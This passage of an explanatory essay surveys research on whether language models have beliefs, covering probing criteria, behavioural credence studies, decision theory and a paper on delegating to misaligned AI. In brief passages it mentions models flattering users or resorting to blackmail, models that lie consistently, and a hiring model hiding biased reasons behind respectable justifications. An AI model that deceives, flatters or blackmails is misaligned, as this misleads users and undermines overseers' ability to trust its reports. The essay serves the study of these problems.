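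Accuracy can be tested only on questions with settled answers. As the 2023 paper argued, truth on these questions coincides with too many other properties for accuracy alone to identify belief. The probes that failed on negated sentences had passed this kind of test.

Coherence requires the readings to obey the axioms of probability, or to be logically consistent if beliefs are all-or-nothing. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should also get the same reading. A method that works on individual sentences should work on combinations of them too, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without some coherence, it would be unclear what the model believed. For example, it might seem confident that seven is larger than two but doubt that two is smaller than or equal to seven.

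Researchers can test coherence without labels, as CCS does, but many things other than belief are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein add the example of truth in another possible world. A representation of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be almost perfectly coherent, and a model that writes good Holmes stories might well have one.

### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one way of decoding beliefs to work across subjects. If a model used the same direction in activation space for cities and for numbers, but with true and false swapped, a probe trained on cities would get the numbers backwards, and the representation would fail this criterion. Researchers want uniformity so that they can train a probe on questions whose answers they know and use it to read beliefs on questions whose answers they don't. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on a subject left out of training,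 which is one way to check for uniformity. But uniformity isn't sufficient either, since a direction that detects the word "not" might work equally well in geography and chemistry.

Marks and Tegmark provided much of the early evidence in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They designed their data partly in response to the failure on negations. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then plotted the activations of three LLaMA-2 models along the directions in which the activations varied most. In the two larger models, true and false statements on a single topic formed visibly separate groups.

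The directions that separated true statements from false ones were often the same for different topics, but not always. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite, whereas in the 70-billion model they were the same. In a middle layer of the 13-billion model, the direction for statements about cities was at right angles to the direction for their negations, though the two lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something less abstract than truth, such as a close association between two things. Beijing and China are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false.

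Herrmann and Levinstein took these results as weak evidence against uniformity. The improvement with size suggests the opposite, as do the general truth directions that Bürger et al. and Ying et al. later found by training on more varied sentences.

### Use

The model must also use the representation as one would use a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a hypothetical shopper who wants to save money and has found two similar record players, one for $50 and one for $75. The model recommends the first because it is cheaper. Researchers then take the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" and push it towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 record player "because it is cheaper", this is evidence that it was using the representation, since one would expect the same advice from someone who wanted to save money and had the two numbers the wrong way round. Advice that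 merely got worse would be weaker evidence, because many ways of damaging a network would have that effect.

Real tests are harder to interpret because nobody knows the overall procedure that determines what a model writes. Grammar is easier to test because the prediction is simple. After "people" the model should favour "are", and if researchers change the representation from plural to singular, it should favour "is". True beliefs have no such fixed effect, since they would help an honest model inform its user and a dishonest one deceive them.

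Marks and Tegmark tested use on a task with a clear expected effect. They gave a model two examples of statements labelled true or false, then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for a label. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some activations that moved the answer towards "true" were at the end of the statement, well after the city's name, so the model probably stores information there about the statement as a whole. In further experiments, they got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The most effective direction was also the simplest, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

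This is good evidence of use, but only in a task where the model is explicitly asked whether a statement is true. It doesn't show that the model uses the same representation when it recommends a record player. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore say that no comprehensive tests of use exist yet.

The use criterion also does not distinguish belief from other states that affect behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to emotion-like representations in language models and finds that use has the best support, because altering these representations changes how often models flatter users or resort to blackmail. Accuracy has no direct analogue for emotions.

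Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural, if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The 2023 paper took its use criterion from the second condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to the first. They don't list the third separately, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. They added coherence and uniformity, since a representation of plural nouns doesn't need to obey the probability axioms.

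### The criteria applied in 2026

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models of the same general type as LLaMA and the GPT series against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, on both the main activation that passes from layer to layer and the output of single attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

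Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which supports use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

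This is the most direct support so far for the view that some models meet the criteria to a useful degree. But the moderate result for coherence matters, because the 2023 probes failed on coherence. The record-player example also sets a higher standard than a reliable change in behaviour, since the change must be one that a false belief would explain.

### Is uniformity part of belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They accept that a model might track the truth using different mechanisms for different subjects, and that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation that researchers could find and read.

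Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because the model has to evaluate the parts of a sentence before the whole. Someone looking for one direction at one layer would call the representation non-uniform, but someone with a theory that predicts the right layer for each sentence could decode it uniformly. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the requirement stays the same and only the way of meeting it changes. Even so, a representation could become more belief-like because researchers had learned something, without any change in the model.

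Requiring uniformity would be odd if the criteria defined belief. It is less odd if they set a standard for what researchers can usefully treat as belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein present them. On that reading, a lack of uniformity makes a lie detector harder to build but is only weak evidence that the model has no beliefs. If neuroscientists found that people store beliefs about faces and about arithmetic in quite different ways, nobody would conclude that people lack either kind of belief.

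Uniformity and use may conflict, since the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found did not seem to guide the model's answers. Researchers may then have to decide which criterion matters more. The case for use is stronger, because use distinguishes a belief from information that is merely present in the model.

### Models that act

The case for looking inside the model rested partly on how little models did in 2024, which is no longer true of them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that divide a programming job into parts, write code across many files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes certain things about the code and wants to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein call this behavior "striking new evidence" but have three reservations: users set the agents' goals, each session starts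 without memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of habits instead of a unified set of aims.

They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

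Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much of this instability remains. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment will go. For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed credence. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

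log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are fitted separately for each question. A higher credence must therefore always make "yes" more likely.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 20 per cent. The same threshold applies if a missed case is penalised four times as heavily as a false alarm. An agent that has a stable credence and aims only to maximise expected points should therefore answer both versions the same way.

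For the most capable models, the credence inferred from one group of answers predicted the other group well, putting 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, against 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often required a higher probability when the choice was worded as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model. Asking a top model directly for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power above chance.

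These results count against Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, at least for capable models making simple choices. But Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions, so it is unknown whether one credence would explain an agent's choices throughout the long tasks that agents now perform.

Long tasks also raise the question of how a model's beliefs should change over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left open. Under the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns E should set its new credence in a claim to its old credence in that claim given E. They doubted that belief requires any such rule, and in 2024 there were no good methods for using probes to test whether a model follows one. They expected stability to matter more if models acquired lasting memory.

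Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on shorter periods. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So the same model can reach different credences from the same facts, depending on how its reasoning goes. This fits the suggestion that beliefs belong partly to a particular conversation and not only to the model. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* leaves open whether beliefs belong to the model or the conversation, especially for models that can play several characters.

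### Belief measurement and safety

Even with better behavioural evidence, safety is still a reason to examine a model's internals. A model that lied consistently in all 16 answers would appear to believe the lie under Smolin and Wilder's method. Its activations might reveal the difference, but the detectors available in 2026 are unreliable at finding it.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a less dramatic risk, in which a company might use a language model to interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model could be influenced by an applicant's race or gender and still give a respectable justification. The company would need some way to check that justification against the model's actual reasons.

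Herrmann and Levinstein regard measuring belief as an important tool for detecting deception, but "not sufficient on its own, or even necessary in general". People can sometimes trust a system without examining its internal states, for example if it reliably reports its own uncertainty. Developers might also build systems that don't deceive, or systems whose workings are understandable by design. They support both efforts, but think measuring belief can play a core role because developers are rapidly producing models that are neither honest nor interpretable by design.

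## Decision theory for agents that are part of the world, 2025 and 2026

Between January and March 2025, while he was still at Groningen, Herrmann published six essays on LessWrong with Levinstein, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni and others. Two are about how much an agent has to assume to reason well about choice and chance. Others are about when to let someone else choose, which also became the subject of a longer paper from UNC.

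### Subjective naturalism

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) sets two conditions on a model of an agent. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about her own acts and beliefs. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever she is certain cannot happen. Both conditions come from treating the agent as one more physical system in the world. The view is "subjective" because it relies on what she thinks is possible.

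Leonard Savage's framework of 1954, which remains fundamental in economics, meets neither condition. Savage separates states, which are outside the agent's control, from consequences. An act f is a function that assigns a consequence f(s) to each state s, and its value is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the agent's credence in the state and u is her utility function. This is the calculation that gave Anna 8 for taking her umbrella and 7 for leaving it at home.

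Savage derives P and u from the agent's preferences among acts, and for this he needs preferences over every function from states to consequences. Anna has two states, rain and dry weather, and three consequences: carrying an umbrella, walking comfortably without one, and getting soaked by rain. That makes nine acts, only two of which she could perform. To find out which state she thinks is likelier, Savage compares acts that swap the same consequences between states. If she leaves the umbrella, she walks comfortably in dry weather and gets soaked in rain. The swapped act gives her a comfortable walk without an umbrella in rain and a soaking by rain in dry weather. If she prefers the first act, she thinks dry weather is likelier, but to make the comparison she has to rank an act she knows is impossible. One could ask her about money bets on the weather instead, but Savage's theorem would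 still require her to rank the impossible acts.

Savage's framework also fails on richness because it allows credences only in states. "I will leave my umbrella at home" describes an act, so Anna has no credence in it.

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. It puts acts, weather and consequences into a single collection of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not". The value of a proposition A is

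U(A) = v(A) / P(A),

where v(A) is the sum, over the ways A could be true, of probability times utility. Suppose Anna's credence that she will leave the umbrella is 0.4, and she thinks her choice has no bearing on the weather. Her credence is then 0.12 that she leaves it and it rains, and 0.28 that she leaves it and it stays dry. So v is 0.12 × 0 + 0.28 × 10 = 2.8, and dividing by 0.4 gives 7, as before. At no point does she have to consider getting soaked by rain on a dry day. For her that is a contradiction, and the framework requires no preferences about contradictions.

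Both evidential and causal decision theory can be stated in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, so the framework alone does not determine what an agent should do. Suppose Anna tends to leave her umbrella after half-hearing a good forecast, so that her credence in rain, given that she leaves it, is only 0.1. Evidential decision theory uses this figure, scores leaving the umbrella at 9, and recommends leaving it. Causal decision theory uses her original credence of 0.3, because leaving the umbrella does not affect the weather, and recommends taking it.

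One drawback of the framework, raised in the discussion under the essay, is that an agent's preferences alone no longer determine its credences, so its beliefs can't be inferred from its choices alone. Suppose an agent thinks X and Y equally likely, with utilities of 1 and −1. Its preferences would also fit credences of 0.75 in X and 0.25 in Y, with utilities of 2/3 and −2. In both cases, "X or Y" has a value of 0 and ranks between X and Y. Extra conditions, such as unbounded utilities or direct judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, restore a unique answer.

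### Objections to richness and austerity

One reader thought this austerity fits badly with counterfactuals. Once Anna is certain she left the umbrella at home, her model has no place for what would have happened if she had taken it. Herrmann had already doubted in 2022 that there is a principled way to say what the world would be like without a given agent. The reply to this reader treats the restriction as an advantage. It describes someone who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one with $100 and one empty, and afterwards learns what was in both. The useful part of "I should have entered room B" is a lesson about the next pair of rooms, though the sentence sounds like a claim about a past that never happened.

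The reader was more worried about a puzzle called transparent Newcomb. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An austere agent who can see what the boxes contain has no reason to leave the $1,000, so the predictor leaves the first box empty. The agent might learn to do better over repeated rounds, but that doesn't help if the choice comes only once. The objection therefore stands for anyone who thinks a rational agent should get the million.

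Another reader objected to richness with a case about the word "today". Someone wakes on seven days with no memory of the previous ones and chooses between two envelopes each time. The location of the money depends on her earlier choices, and if she always picks the same envelope, the money is in the other one on six of the seven days. The reader argued that no credence in "today the money is in envelope 1" leads her to act sensibly, and that the sentence doesn't describe a proper event, since it can be true on one day and false on the next. The reply was that richness only requires a model to include the credences an agent actually has, whether or not they are sensible, and that "today" first needs a precise meaning. A credence of one half also weakens the objection, since it gives her no reason to favour either envelope and is about right if she picks more or less at random.

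A more technical objection is that an event with probability zero can still happen. If a physical constant could take any value in a range, each exact value may have probability zero, yet one of them is correct. Another reader suggested that the framework avoids this problem because its propositions are "atomless", meaning that each can be divided into narrower ones without end. It can then include the proposition that the constant lies in some tiny interval, but not that it has one exact value. This preserves austerity but makes the framework somewhat less rich, because people do seem able to consider the exact value.

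One could also defend Savage by broadening his terms so that "states" include facts about the agent. That would help with richness but not obviously with austerity, since the agent would still have to rank every function from the new states to consequences. Herrmann thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's framework also needs additions before it can represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something.

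### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Austerity removes impossible events from an agent's model. In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) ask whether the agent can also do without objective chances. In the title, the "map" is a person's picture of the world and the "territory" is the world itself.

People often say that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, as if this were a fact about the coin. On one account, the chance is the frequency of heads in an endless series of tosses. But no one sees an endless series, and adding a million tails at the start would not change its long-run frequency. On another account, the chance is a physical tendency of the coin, but Herrmann and colleagues think this adds something mysterious to physics.

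They turn instead to a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person's credences about a series of coin tosses are exchangeable if they do not depend on the order of the results. With three tosses, for example, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads must get the same credence. Suppose Anna gives a credence of 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. Her credence that the first toss will land heads is 1/2. If it does, her credence in heads on the second toss is 2/3, and if that also lands heads, her credence in heads on the third is 3/4. She learns from the tosses, which she could not do if she thought they were independent, with a known 1/2 chance of heads.

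De Finetti proved that if credences about an infinite series are exchangeable, there is a weighting μ of the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for any particular sequence of n tosses with h heads,

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dμ(θ).

The right-hand side is the credence of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing heads, and whose uncertainty about θ is described by μ. Anna's credences match those of someone who considers every value of θ equally likely, and they continue to match as the results come in, because updating on the tosses has the same effect as updating one's opinion about θ. Anna can therefore use all the statistics of unknown chances without believing that such chances exist. Likewise, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60 per cent chance of success may just be summarising exchangeable beliefs about patients, updated on many cases.

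One reader pointed out that the theorem needs an infinite series. If Anna draws both balls from an urn that holds one red and one blue, the orders red-blue and blue-red each have a probability of 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. No mixture of fixed chances matches this, because any such mixture gives some probability to drawing the same colour twice. Herrmann replied that a finite exchangeable series is always equivalent to a mixture of draws without replacement, and that the difference from de Finetti's result shrinks as the series gets longer.

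Another reader objected that someone could have a credence of 10 per cent that a perfectly symmetrical coin will land heads, and that subjective probability gives no grounds for calling this a mistake. The theorem indeed doesn't determine which exchangeable credences are reasonable. If Anna's μ gives some weight to every part of the range, a long run of tosses will bring her credence close to the observed frequency, but no tosses will change it if she puts all the weight on 0.1.

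Herrmann and colleagues similarly argue that exchangeable beliefs about the data are enough to justify machine learning methods for which people often assume that data points are independent and come from one fixed distribution. They also speculate that AI systems, like people, might come to treat a useful hidden quantity as real.

### Chance in quantum mechanics

Two readers replied that an essay about chance cannot set quantum mechanics aside, because it is the best theory of matter available and gives probabilities for what an experimenter will observe. One added that probability could be in both the map and the territory, so showing how to put it in the map doesn't remove it from the territory.

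Herrmann agreed with much of this. The theorem shows that ordinary statistical reasoning can do without chances, though it doesn't rule them out. He takes this as strong evidence against treating chance as real in cases like a face-down playing card or a chaotic system that follows deterministic laws. Quantum mechanics is an open case. In the GRW version, quantum states collapse at random without anyone measuring them, so chance is a basic part of the theory, and Herrmann thinks nobody should rule it out. Bohm's and Everett's versions are deterministic. In Everett's, every outcome occurs in some branch of the world, and physicists and philosophers who want probabilities from it usually add a principle about how a rational observer should think. Herrmann says this makes those probabilities look more like part of how we represent the world than part of the world itself.

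The first reader answered, fairly, that the title goes further than this. The theorem does not establish the essay's claim that chances are "not fundamental properties of reality".

Another reader suggested that game theory requires real randomness, because in some games the best strategy is to choose at random. Herrmann cited work by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger in which each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe what the other players expect. Their model also includes the players' own actions in the state of the world, which richness requires and Savage's framework rules out.

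### Deference and local trust

*Deference and Delegation*, the series to which some of the other essays belong, proposes that you should defer to someone when you would prefer them to make decisions for you. Older theories say that you should adopt an expert's credences, which leads to contradiction if the expert isn't certain of being the expert. The series informally presents a 2021 paper in which Kevin Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues proved that you should let someone with your values make any decision for you if and only if you "totally trust" them. This means that on learning that their estimate of a quantity is at least t, you would also estimate it to be at least t. *Local Trust* applies the idea to single questions and connects it to accuracy. You totally trust someone on a question exactly when you expect their estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure.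 You can totally trust someone without copying their estimates. Suppose a friend puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent before every rainy day and 40 per cent before every dry one, while you always say 50. You would never do worse by letting her choose your bets on rain, but when she says 60 per cent, you should be certain it will rain. Herrmann has since written "Deference and Decision" with Gerard Rothfus, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

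### Delegating to a misaligned agent

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a December 2025 paper by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, extended this work to agents with different values, particularly AI systems. Levinstein, a co-author, was by then at both Anthropic and Illinois, but he did most of the research as Illinois faculty. In the paper, the team weighs three properties of an agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how well its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the range of options it has.

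Their main theorem shows that, under some assumptions about the available acts, a person would let an agent make any decision only if the agent were nearly perfectly aligned with her. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, and then preferred one act to another, the agent would have to prefer it too.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she always opens it, she gets 2 points on average. Bob can first look into another box, which rules out one of the two wrong values. If he shared her values, his decisions would earn her 2.33 points on average. But opening a box also gives Bob a private gain of 4 points or a private loss of 3, with equal probability, which makes him either too eager or too reluctant to open it. His decisions earn her only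 1.92 points on average, so she should decide for herself.

An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can reverse the verdict on whether to delegate to it. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but he has access to five boxes and she has access to only three. The two extra boxes never contain a loss. When a box is drawn at random from those available, Alice gets 0.67 points on average and Bob gets 1.90, so she would gain from delegating even if he kept one point each time as a fee. Greater reach can also be harmful, because it may give an agent access to much worse options.

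In another, less convincing example, Alice pays a risk-averse Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him, but by their figures his decisions are worth only about $23 to her on average, so she would do better to leave the box closed. Their general point still holds, because hiring him would make sense for a smaller fee.

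To apply the method, a person needs credences about what the agent believes and wants, and about which problems it will face. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the person and the agent both maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge is rarely true, particularly of neural networks. They argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify even for such an agent, it will be harder for one whose aims are unclear. For repeated low-stakes decisions, they suggest learning from experience whether to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm moved towards the best policy. They also propose letting the problems an agent faces depend on the state of the world, in the spirit of Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), a work from Irvine that is very probably his doctoral dissertation.
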